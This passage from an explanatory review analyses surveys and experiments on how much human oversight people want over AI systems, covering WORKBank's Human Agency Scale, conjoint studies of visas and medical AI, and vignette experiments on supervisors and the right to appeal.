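Workers rarely asked to be in charge throughout (H5). The middle level, H3, in which human and agent are equal partners, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. One editor of travel brochures was reluctant to use AI at all and, if forced to, would check every suggestion it made. At the other end of the scale, the experts rated 16 occupations mostly H1, including travel agents, proofreaders and computer programmers.

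### How far the raters agreed among themselves

Shao and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts' alpha for human involvement was 0.511, so their disagreement was about 49% of what shuffling their ratings among the tasks would produce. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, and anything below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

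The low alpha suggests that experts often disagreed with each other. If so, their vote will often differ from the workers' vote even where the two groups hold similar views overall, so the 26.9% match rate probably exaggerates how far apart workers and experts are. Random disagreement is less likely to explain why workers came out higher almost twice as often as experts did. The direction of the gap is therefore better evidence that the groups differ than the low match rate is.

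Workers differed among themselves as well. Shao and colleagues analysed how much workers wanted AI to take over each task, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, income and attitudes to AI. They split the remaining variance into a part that comes from differences between tasks (0.066) and a part that comes from everything else, including differences between people who rated the same task (1.254). The share due to the task is:

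0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

Only 5% of that variance comes from the task. Averaging over several workers helps, but not enough. A standard formula (Spearman-Brown) predicts how closely the averages from one set of eight workers would correlate with those from another set of eight:

(8 × 0.05) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.30

A correlation of 0.30 is weak, so individual tasks could rank quite differently with new participants. Shao and colleagues found a much higher share, about 40%, in a subset of 238 tasks, but they had selected those tasks because workers agreed about them and because their averages were unusually high or low. Selecting tasks this way would raise the share in almost any data. These calculations concern the wish for automation, and the ratings of collaboration may be more stable. Still, WORKBank is better suited to identifying broad patterns than to deciding how closely people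 should supervise a particular task.

### Needed or wanted?

Shao and colleagues compare workers' "desired" levels with experts' "feasible" ones, although they asked workers about need. Suppose a bookkeeper picks H4 for a task and experts pick H2. Her answer could mean that she wants to stay involved in work that software could do almost alone, or that she thinks the software would do it badly without her. In the second case, she and the experts disagree about a fact, and a trial of the software could prove one of them wrong.

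This difference could explain all of the gap or none of it. If every worker answered literally, the 47.5% shows only that workers rate the software's abilities lower than experts do, not what workers want. If every worker ignored the wording and gave a preference, the figure compares what workers want with what experts think is possible. Some workers probably did each, but the two votes alone are not enough to work out how many.

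Other parts of the survey suggest that beliefs about how much human involvement a task needs strongly influenced workers' answers. Workers who chose H3 or higher could tick reasons why the task called for collaboration. Six of the seven options describe the task, for instance that it requires specialist knowledge or that someone must check the quality. Only one mentions a wish to control high-stakes decisions. In the spoken interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or abilities, 23% feared for their jobs and 16% disliked its lack of human qualities.

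Workers were asked separately how much they wanted AI to take over each task, and their average answer was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks. A worker can thus be glad to hand over a task and still think that today's software would need a lot of help with it. WORKBank's data are public, so researchers could count how many of the 401 tasks on which workers chose more involvement are also tasks they would rather keep. Better software would be least likely to close the gap on those tasks.

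Self-interest may also have influenced the answers. Shao and colleagues warn that some workers may have held back their honest views because they worried about job security or surveillance. For example, a bookkeeper who suspects that software could replace her has a reason to say that it requires her constant involvement.

Two later studies also describe the scale as a measure of preferred human involvement: *From Tool to Agent* (2026) and *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026), which adapts it to graduate students' tasks such as summarising articles and debugging code. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies the scale to records of actual use, to measure how much control the human keeps. How much human involvement is needed, how much people prefer and how much control they keep can all differ, so results from these studies are not directly comparable even though they use the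 same five levels.

### What has changed since early 2025

The experts rated the AI systems of early 2025, and some of those ratings are now badly out of date, most clearly those for mathematics. Mathematics and aerospace engineering were the only two occupations that the experts placed mostly at H5. Mathematicians who took part had a similarly low opinion of AI, which one of them called "useless at this moment".

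In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026). A system that works this way does not need continuous human involvement to solve a problem. Another mathematician in WORKBank had wondered whether AI could come up with something new instead of solving "problems people craft". These solutions do not settle that question, because people still supplied the problems.

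If experts rated the 844 tasks again today, they would probably choose lower levels for many of them. Workers might too, since they have also watched the software improve. The gap between the two groups could therefore have grown or shrunk since 2025, and only repeating the survey would show which.

### Workers and the people who build AI

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares workers' and developers' views on 171 O*NET tasks in 22 occupations. The survey included 202 American workers who knew the tasks well and 197 developers, most of them in software, data, IT or machine learning jobs. At least three people from each group rated each task. Workers described what they would want from an AI system that helped with the task, and developers described what they would build.

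Both questionnaires ended with the Human Agency Scale, but the paper gives no results for it, so readers cannot directly compare the oversight judgements. The paper also has the same ambiguity as WORKBank, because it describes the scale as a measure of "desired" collaboration, while respondents rated how much collaboration "would be needed".

In the published comparison, participants rated twelve traits of the AI system's character. Two matter for supervision: whether the system explains its decisions or just makes them quickly, and whether it is open to challenge or treats its decisions as final. A supervisor can hardly correct a decision she does not understand or one the system does not let her change.

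Ranjit and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a language model, to simulate workers and developers and extend the survey to 10,131 tasks. For the original 171 tasks, there are therefore two measures of the average gap between the groups on a five-point scale, one from people and one from the simulation.

| Trait | People's ratings | Simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explains its decisions or decides fast | 1.37 | 0.78 |
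| Straightforward or polite | 1.21 | 1.94 |
| Open to challenge or final | 0.85 | 0.33 |

The paper's main finding is that workers want straightforward AI while developers aim for polite AI. People's own answers support this, but the simulation made the gap about 60% larger. It also greatly reduced the gap on explanations, which was the largest of the twelve in the human ratings. The simulated answers are therefore a poor substitute for real ones on questions about oversight.

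The human figures average the size of each gap and ignore its direction, so the 1.37 does not show whether workers or developers cared more about explanations. Part of every gap in the table is also noise, because with as few as three people from each group rating a task, even groups with identical views would differ somewhat. Ranjit and colleagues are therefore probably right to class openness to challenge as a trait on which the groups agree, despite a gap of 0.85.

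### Medicine, law and the military

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether AI would have a positive impact over the next 20 years in various areas, including medicine and criminal justice. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences. Stanford HAI includes the survey in its report.

| Area | AI experts expecting a positive impact | Public expecting a positive impact | Gap in percentage points |
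|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| Criminal justice | 32% | 19% | 13 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI in medicine, but only about a third of them expected AI to do good in criminal justice. The public strongly resists AI in criminal justice, as the American answers on parole showed, so the two groups partly agree about where AI is least welcome.

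As with the Ipsos survey, however, people's optimism about AI does not show how much oversight they think it needs. Expertise in AI also does not make someone a specialist in medicine or law. Doctors know how often scans are ambiguous and who is held responsible for a missed tumour, and patients have to live with the result. To learn whether doctors want less supervision of medical AI than patients do, researchers would have to show both groups the same system and offer them the same options for overseeing it.

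In WORKBank, lawyers judged their own tasks and mostly chose H3, one level more human involvement than the AI experts chose. This suggests that legal specialists see more need for a human than AI specialists do, but the survey leaves out clients and defendants, who might want even more human involvement. Lawyers also have a financial interest in how much of their work AI takes over.

Neither Pew's survey nor WORKBank can be used to compare the public's mixed views on autonomous weapons with those of military officers, because Pew's list of areas did not include defence and WORKBank covers civilian occupations. Officers might accept less human control because they value speed, or insist on more because they would be responsible for a mistaken strike.

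### Specialists judging their own work

Surveying software developers is a useful way to test whether specialists want less oversight in general or only in other people's fields, because developers know AI tools well and the tools are changing their own jobs. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), 448 developers at Microsoft described in their own words where they wanted AI in their work and which parts they did not want it to handle.

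Three language models then sorted the 1,535 resulting task descriptions into five levels by the most autonomy the developer would accept. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed very closely with the models (alpha = 0.93). This alpha measures whether people and models read the same text in the same way, which is much easier than agreeing on how much help an AI system needs, so it is not comparable with the experts' 0.511 in WORKBank.

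| Most autonomy the developer would accept | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| No AI, suggestions only, or AI work that takes effect after the developer approves it | 74% |
| AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto it | 10% |
| AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement | 16% |

In about three-quarters of the responses, developers would accept no more automation than a human in the loop allows. Surprisingly, full automation was more popular in the rest than an optional veto. Developers who were willing to give up approval often seem to have seen little point in monitoring the work. A veto requires someone to keep paying attention, which may be more tiring than either approving the work or leaving it alone.

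Compared with coding, developers were more willing to hand over testing and security checks and less willing to hand over design. They were least willing to hand over a group of activities that included mentoring, learning and communicating with colleagues. For this group, the odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were about a third of those for coding. One developer said of mentoring and training newcomers, "It's a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology."

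Developers also accepted less autonomy for tasks they identified with and enjoyed. Some wanted to keep writing code because they like it, even though they believed AI could do it. WORKBank's question about need could not isolate this wish to stay involved, which is unrelated to errors. Responsibility had a narrower effect. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, but were still open to its suggestions. One said of reviewing code, "marking my approval puts my name on it".

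The type of task and the measured characteristics of developers explained about 7% of the variance in how much AI autonomy they accepted. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%. Even within one company and one profession, developers thus differed considerably in how closely they thought AI should be supervised.

Only 14.9% of the 8,000 developers who received the survey responded, and Choudhuri and colleagues dropped many of those because they wrote too little to classify. The developers also worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages their use, but Choudhuri and colleagues argue that this makes the developers' reluctance more telling, since staff elsewhere may want to keep even more control.

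The AI experts and the Microsoft developers were answering different questions. The experts judged what software could do, and they often thought a task needed less human involvement than the workers who do it did. The developers said what they would allow, and they mostly insisted on approving AI's work on their own tasks. The same person could give both answers, so the two studies don't show that specialists are readier to remove people from other people's work than from their own. The AI experts even rated computer programmers mostly H1, although programming is close to what many of them do themselves.

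The type of expertise people have may matter more than whether the work is in their own field. At Microsoft, developers with more experience of AI tools accepted more autonomy, but years of experience in software made no clear difference. In WORKBank, people with more than ten years in their occupation were slightly more in favor of automation than those with one or two years. Neither study suggests that long experience in a field makes people resist automating it. The link between AI experience and accepting autonomy could run in either direction, because people who trust AI tools use them more, and using them may build trust.

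## Choice experiments: what people trade for a human decision-maker

The developers at Microsoft could insist on approving an AI system's work without giving anything up, and most survey questions about oversight involve no trade-off either. In practice, a human decision-maker may be slower, more expensive or more error-prone than software. Some researchers have therefore run experiments in which people choose between options that each have advantages and disadvantages. Having a human decision-maker usually makes an option more attractive, but how much more depends heavily on what else the options offer.

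### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options or rate them, and the researchers vary all the options' features at random. Here is an invented example. A bank repeatedly shows its customers two loan systems and asks which they prefer. The systems differ in whether an employee approves each decision and in how many decisions out of 100 are wrong. Suppose customers choose each kind of system this often when it appears:

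| Invented loan system | 2 errors in 100 | 10 errors in 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee approves each decision | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| Software decides alone | 55% | 30% | 42.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

Having an employee raises a system's chance of being chosen by 57.5 − 42.5 = 15 percentage points, and greater accuracy raises it by 62.5 − 37.5 = 25 points. Researchers call each of these an average marginal component effect, which is how much one feature changes an option's chance of being chosen, averaged over all the other features. Because the features vary at random, systems with an employee are no more accurate on average than systems without one, so accuracy cannot explain the 15 points.

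Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, criticise conventional surveys because respondents never have to trade one value against another, which makes it hard to tell which matters more. If the bank had simply asked customers whether they wanted an employee involved and whether they wanted fewer errors, most would probably have said yes to both. When the invented customers have to choose, they pick accurate software on its own 55% of the time and an error-prone system with an employee 45% of the time.

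However, the result depends on the range of values tested for each feature. If the bank had compared 2 errors with 3, accuracy would have seemed to matter very little. An average can also hide disagreement, since an effect of zero could mean that no customers care whether an employee is involved, or that half want one and half would rather avoid one.

### Visas and parking permits in Britain

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used this method with an online panel of 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents compared five pairs of systems for processing work visas and five pairs for residents' parking permits. In each system, an algorithm made 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decision and an official made the rest.

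Each person saw one of two versions of the parking task. In the first, permits depended on location, and the council had little discretion. In the second, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and the council had a lot of discretion. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
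| Official makes 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost is £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Giving humans a large share of the decision clearly raised acceptance for visas and, less certainly, for parking permits involving little discretion. For permits involving much discretion, a large share made no detectable difference, and a 25% share did better. Horvath and colleagues conclude that respondents preferred to cap human involvement at 25% in that case. The evidence for this is weak, a single four-point estimate that the paper marks as significant only at the lenient 10% level. A safer conclusion is that giving officials a larger share of these decisions did not make the system more popular.

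Even that is surprising, because Biały and colleagues found in their review that human control mattered less to people in routine tasks, and deciding who needs a permit takes more judgement than checking an address. Perhaps some respondents expected officials with a lot of discretion to be inconsistent or to favour some people over others. The experiment did not test this, though Horvath and colleagues suggest that trust in different parts of the administration may matter.

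They had also expected human involvement to compensate for a system's faults. If people want an official to catch the algorithm's errors, they should value the official more when the algorithm is 80% accurate than when it is 99% accurate. For visas, the benefit of a 75% human share was only two points smaller with the more accurate algorithm, and the standard error was also two points. The parking results didn't support the idea either. Respondents may have wanted a human for other reasons, or judged each row of the table without thinking about how the features would work together.

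The design probably understates how much people care about having a human. An administrator processed the application in every system, even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so no option clearly removed people. None removed the AI either, although many respondents to the Swiss survey had wanted that. The meaning of making 75% of a decision is also unclear. The algorithm might decide three applications out of four, or its recommendation might carry three-quarters of the weight in each.

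Respondents reacted strongly to losing the right of appeal. They were not told who would hear an appeal, but many probably imagined a person. If so, they cared more about being able to have a wrong decision corrected later than about how much of the original decision an official made.

People who preferred to deal with officials in person or by phone favoured visa systems with more human involvement, while people who preferred apps were largely indifferent. Respondents' knowledge of AI, measured by a short quiz, had no significant effect on how much human involvement they wanted.

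### Human or algorithm?

*Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) offered 3,971 Americans a choice between a human and an algorithm, rather than the mixtures of the two offered to the British respondents. The participants were recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read about one of four decisions, which determined whether they would get a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, a fine for a traffic offence or a gift card from a coffee shop. The survey randomly assigned them a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, described how the two compared, and let them switch.

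The two law professors summarise their results in *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, published by the American think tank Brookings. Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. The algorithm was never slower or more expensive than the human, and was often faster or cheaper, so a different mix of advantages would have produced a different majority.

The comparisons without such advantages are more informative. When the error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human. The share was similar when both decision-makers had a low error rate (60%) or a high one (64%). Most people therefore preferred a human when it cost them nothing, but many gave up that preference for a practical benefit:

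- **Price:** 61% chose the algorithm when it offered a lower cost or a larger benefit, compared with 43% when the terms were equal.
- **Speed:** 57% chose it when it was faster, compared with 48% when it was not.
- **Accuracy:** 74% chose the more accurate option when one had a high error rate and the other a low one.

Some people accepted a risk of error in return for money. When the price was the same, 26% chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy, but 42% did when the algorithm offered a better deal.

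Bambauer and Risch conclude that price matters more than accuracy, but the percentages don't obviously support this. With equal accuracy, people split about evenly, so a clear advantage in accuracy shifted choices by roughly 24 points, compared with 18 for price. Either effect would change with the size of the advantage, and the survey's discounts were large. For example, the algorithm's gift card was worth $15 and the human's $5.

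The default option had a surprisingly large effect. Of the people initially assigned to an algorithm, 62% stayed with it, while 42% of those assigned to a human switched to the algorithm. Starting with the algorithm therefore raised its share by 20 percentage points, even though the random assignment gave people no reason to prefer it. People switched more often when they had a good reason. For example, 72% left a human with a high error rate for an algorithm with a low one.

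This matters for any bank that lets software decide loans unless the applicant asks for a person. Some applicants who don't ask would have stayed with a human just as readily if the bank had assigned them one, so a low number of requests doesn't prove that applicants are content with the software.

Bambauer and Risch also found that people wanted a human more when the stakes were higher. For the traffic fine, 56% chose a human, while for the gift card, 56.4% chose the algorithm. But 58.4% chose the algorithm for the bank loan, which most people would consider more important than a fine of a few hundred dollars. The kind of judgement involved explains these three results better than the stakes do. In the traffic case, a court has to decide whether the driver broke the law by slowing down at a stop sign without quite stopping, as the driver believes most people do, and a driver in that position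 may hope for a sympathetic judge.

The survey excluded more serious decisions, such as criminal sentencing, by design. It also did not offer the option of an algorithm supervised by a human, so it measured whether people would accept an algorithm in place of a human. Someone who chose the algorithm for its price might still have wanted an employee to check the result.

### A doctor's responsibility for medical AI

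In medicine, researchers have asked about arrangements in which a doctor remains involved. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 Danish adults. Each respondent made twelve choices, each time picking one of three AI systems to diagnose or treat them in hospital, or rejecting all three. The researchers used a statistical model to score how attractive each version of a feature made a system, then converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100.

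Toh and colleagues repeated the survey with 596 people in Singapore between August and October 2023. The same three features came out on top.

| Feature | Weight in Denmark | Weight in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| How well the decision can be explained | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether the system has been tested for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
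| How well the system performs | 6.6% | about 9% |
| Whether it is also used for severe illness | 1.5% | about 11% |
| Whether it suggests diagnoses or treatments | 3.0% | about 5% |

In Denmark, making the doctor responsible instead of the system raised the score by 3.80 points. That was more than six times the 0.59-point increase from improving the system's performance from "equally good" as a physician's to "significantly better".

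None of the systems performed worse than a doctor, however. Ploug and colleagues chose this range because they thought hospitals would be unlikely to introduce a worse system, and they acknowledge that including one would probably have given performance more weight. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that patients are indifferent to bad diagnoses.

"Responsible" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a doctor reviews every recommendation, or only that a patient can sue the doctor if the treatment goes wrong. Respondents may have taken the alternative, a system that is itself responsible, to mean that nobody would answer for a mistake. The Danish result is strong evidence that people want an accountable doctor, but much weaker evidence about how closely they want the doctor to check the AI's work.

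It would be tempting to conclude from the table that people in Singapore care less about a doctor's responsibility than Danes do. But the two teams seem to have calculated the weights differently. The Danish percentages match each feature's best average score divided by the sum of the best scores:

1.900 ÷ (1.900 + 1.106 + 0.602 + 0.267 + 0.123 + 0.060) ≈ 46.8%

Toh and colleagues calculated each feature's weight from the distance between its highest and lowest scores, apparently for each respondent separately. If half of the respondents want AI only for minor illnesses and the other half want it for severe ones too, their scores cancel out in a group average, but each person's weight for severity can still be high. This may explain part of the jump from 1.5% to about 11%. Because the weights must add up to 100, a higher weight for severity leaves less for responsibility. The order of the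 top three features is better evidence than the size of the differences between them.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, included the poor performance that the Danish survey left out. Between December 2024 and 1 January 2025, 3,000 American adults chose between pairs of medical visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash from a photograph. The presence of a clinician raised a visit's chance of being chosen by 18.4 percentage points. Compared with an AI system that was worse than a general practitioner, the effects of better performance were:

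- **As good as a general practitioner:** +19.1 points
- **As good as a specialist:** +24.8 points
- **Better than a specialist:** +32.5 points

Over the whole range, the AI's performance mattered more than having a clinician. But the Danish starting point is closer to an AI that already matches a general practitioner. Improving such an AI until it beats a specialist adds 32.5 − 19.1 = 13.4 points, less than the clinician adds. The headline results of the American and Danish surveys are therefore easier to reconcile than they appear. People care a great deal about avoiding a bad system, but once the system is about as good as an ordinary doctor, they value a human more than further improvement.

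Bracic and colleagues treat the clinician's presence as a stand-in for a human in the loop. Patients might also want a clinician in the room to answer questions or examine the rash more closely, so the 18.4 points may reflect more than supervision of the AI. Oversight from a distance also mattered. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1 points, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre. Certification by a local hospital added 7.8.

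### Which jobs would Americans hand to AI?

All these experiments compare systems that people might use soon. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey that looked further ahead. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked 2,357 American adults whether AI should take over various occupations, first with its current abilities and then with much greater ones. The comparison separates objections about performance, which disappear in the second case, from those that remain and may be objections of principle.

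In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant rated 10 of 940 occupations twice, using the official O*NET descriptions. For the second rating, they imagined that AI could outperform humans in the job's core tasks at a much lower cost. This was not a conjoint experiment, because everyone answered both questions in the same order.

A majority supported automating 30.0% of occupations with current AI and 58.3% with better, cheaper AI. Objections faded for occupations such as clerks, transportation planners and data entry keyers, but people continued to reject automation for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Using AI as an aid was much less controversial. According to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), 94% of respondents favoured it with today's AI and nearly 96% with a more advanced version.

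Moral repugnance does not account for every occupation that still lacked majority support for automation. Friis and Riley measured moral objections separately, with seven statements such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". They classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate only if its average score was clearly above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. About 12% of occupations qualified, including funeral directors, athletes and artists. If all of these were among the 41.7% without majority support, roughly 30% of occupations were not clearly repugnant to automate but lacked majority support even when AI was better and cheaper. Nuclear reactor operators and bakers seem to belong to this group.

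The boundaries between categories are also less exact than the percentages make them look. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.75 points in an occupation's repugnance scores, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points either way, so the average would have to reach about 4.7 to be clearly above the midpoint of 4. With more raters, some occupations classed as ambivalent would probably be reclassified as repugnant and others as permissible.

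The increase from 30% to 58% may partly reflect what respondents thought the researchers expected. Anyone who has just rejected AI because of its current abilities can guess how their answer is supposed to change when those abilities improve. The second question also combined better performance with a lower cost, so it is impossible to know how much each contributed. Price had an effect in the study by Bambauer and Risch, so the lower cost may explain some of the increase.

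*Performance or Principle*, the working paper by Friis and Riley, argues that most resistance to AI depends on how well it performs. By contrast, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. The two results are compatible because the first counts occupations and the second counts people. Support for automating an occupation can pass 50% when undecided people change their minds, even if the firmest opponents never do. People may also be wrong about how they would react. Riley notes that the survey did not ask about respondents' own occupations, and that they may feel less comfortable once automation begins.

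This kind of question may be too broad when it asks about a whole occupation. In their own research with academics and communications professionals, Downes and colleagues found that people accepted AI for some tasks but not others. One academic would use generative AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Similarly, someone who doesn't want AI to listen to a therapist's patients may still accept it for scheduling and billing.

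## Experiments on wording and on the presence of a human supervisor

Unlike a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of an AI system at once, a vignette experiment can change just one, such as whether a person supervises the system or whether the description calls it "AI" or "an algorithm". Researchers show each version to a different random group of people. Adding a human raised trust or perceived fairness in some of these experiments but not in others, and the human's role may explain the difference. Changing what the system was called generally had a smaller effect than changing its task.

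Most of the experiments measured trust or fairness rather than how much oversight people thought a system needed. Someone who trusts a loan system more when a human supervises it probably favours having a supervisor, but might still find the unsupervised system good enough.

### Adding a human to the decision

*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025, AI & Society) reports an online survey in which 2,100 people in Hungary read about hypothetical decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. One group read about decisions with human involvement and the other about automated decisions by AI. People found the decisions with human involvement more trustworthy in every area except investment. A good understanding of AI, few worries about privacy and an open personality each seemed to reduce the loss of trust in the automated decisions.

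The paper describes the AI's role both as supporting decisions and as making them, so the kind of human involvement Hungarians valued is less clear than the fact that they valued it. The exception for investment may not hold for all financial matters either. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people were more willing to trust AI with financial advice when a human adviser used it as a tool.

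A more specific kind of supervision had no such benefit. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 participants about Kim, who applies for a loan online and is rejected a few hours later. In some versions an algorithm handles the application alone, while in others a bank employee checks the decision if the algorithm's confidence is low. The experiment also varied whether the bank explained its decision, whether Kim could contest it, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

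The employee made no detectable difference to how fair people found the procedure. A sample that is too small can produce the same result, so Yurrita and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 7.4 times as likely if the employee had no effect as if the employee had some effect. This is moderate evidence of no effect, though a slight effect is still possible.

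Opposing effects may also cancel out in the overall score, which averaged answers to seven questions about the procedure, including whether it was consistent and free of bias. In an exploratory analysis, participants seemed to find the process less consistent and more biased when a human was involved. People may like that an employee can spot mistakes but still worry that the employee will favor some applicants.

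Giving a human a larger role did make a difference in Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The 223 participants read about a municipality that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals, as Amsterdam had proposed. In one version, the system worked entirely on its own. In the other, it only flagged suspicious rentals, and a person evaluated each case and made the final decision.

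Participants thought the municipality more competent and better intentioned when a human had the final say. They also rated the whole process fairer, by an estimated 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. The municipality's average score for benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, but stayed below the midpoint.

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains why the two experiments had different results. At the municipality, a human in the loop decided every flagged case, while the bank's employee was only a backstop. They also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which having a person supervise every decision an algorithm made did not clearly increase fairness either. This may be because people doubt that someone who watches a machine will do much.

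But other differences between the experiments could also be responsible. Having a human involved may matter more in the municipality's case because a landlord cannot choose another municipality, whereas a rejected borrower can try another bank. A better test would keep the loan the same and vary only whether the employee decides, checks every decision or checks a few. Until someone runs it, survey questions that mention "human oversight" without specifying the person's role are hard to interpret, because respondents may be imagining different roles.

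### Can a supervisor inspire too much trust?

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, warns that human oversight can create unwarranted trust. There is strong evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but much less evidence that the human makes the system safer. A person working with an AI rarely outperforms the AI alone, and sometimes introduces errors into correct outputs. A hospital could therefore win patients' trust by having a doctor oversee its AI, even if the doctor doesn't improve the decisions.

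The article describes two hypothetical hospitals that use a tool called DocBot to plan treatments. One hospital follows the plans automatically, while the other has doctors review them. If DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, doctors diagnose 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, 100 patients would divide up as follows.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DocBot right | 72 | 18 |
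| DocBot wrong | 8 | 2 |

Only DocBot is right in 18 cases, and only the doctor is right in eight. If the doctor overruled DocBot whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%, and if she always agreed with it, accuracy would stay at 90%. To improve on DocBot, she has to correct more mistakes than she adds. If she corrected six of the eight mistakes and wrongly overruled three of the 18 correct answers, accuracy would rise to 93%.

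Oversight can help even when the supervisor is less accurate than the machine, but only if she has some idea of when to doubt herself. Automation bias makes DocBot's mistakes even harder for her to notice. A patient who hears only that "a doctor reviews every plan" cannot tell whether the review raises accuracy, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

Patients may also expect the doctor to explain DocBot's reasoning or to change its plan if they object. These expectations can be wrong too, since the doctor may not understand the output or may lack the authority to overrule it. In-Mind also suggests that a human whose role is purely symbolic may make AI feel more familiar, much as a picture of a credit card makes paying by phone feel more familiar.

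The loan experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a human reassures people, because participants did not view the bank detectably more favorably when an employee was involved. Even when a human does increase trust, the increase does not prove that the trust is unwarranted. In the rental experiment, people rated the municipality's procedure as fairer when a human made the decision, and they may have been right. To find out, researchers would have to measure both how much the human reassures people and how much the human improves the decisions.

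They could also test whether people's trust depends on how well the doctors catch mistakes. One group might read that doctors catch most of DocBot's mistakes, another that doctors miss most of them, and a third only that doctors review the plans. If the third group trusted the hospital as much as the first, people would seem to assume that oversight works well unless told otherwise. If all three groups trusted it equally, people would seem to want the doctor for some reason other than catching mistakes. Neither the loan experiment nor the rental experiment varied how well the human did the job.

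The nearest evidence is the British visa experiment by Horvath and colleagues, in which people valued officials almost as much when the algorithm was more accurate as when it was less accurate. But the experiment did not vary the officials' accuracy, so it does not show how people would react to news of a careless supervisor.

### Accountability and the right to appeal

A supervisor who does not improve accuracy may still be worth having, because a named person can be held responsible for a decision and someone with authority can hear an objection. In-Mind accepts much of this and calls the EU AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" for focusing almost entirely on reducing risks. It recommends deciding what a supervisor is for, then giving that person the training and working conditions the role requires. A doctor whose job is to answer patients' questions needs different preparation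 from one who searches for errors.

People seem to care about accountability. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variance in how acceptable the uses were, and each contributed. The figure is so high partly because it covers differences between uses and leaves out disagreement between individuals. The study is also correlational, and people who dislike a use for some other reason may be inclined to think that nobody would answer for its mistakes.

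The loan experiment tested appeals more directly. Participants rated the procedure as clearly fairer when the bank let Kim contest the rejection, and this right explained about 14% of the variance in ratings that the experiment's other factors left unexplained. Some participants read that Kim could object and send new information to the original decision-maker, human or software. Others read that a different person would review the case from the beginning. Both kinds of appeal raised fairness ratings, with no significant difference between them. At the fully automated bank, an appeal to the same software therefore helped about as much as an appeal to a human.

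Part of this effect comes from how the experiment measured fairness. One of the seven questions about the procedure was whether its outcome could be corrected, and almost anyone who has just read about a right of appeal will rate that higher. Even with an appeal, participants sometimes gave low ratings to Kim's chance to express a view and influence the outcome.

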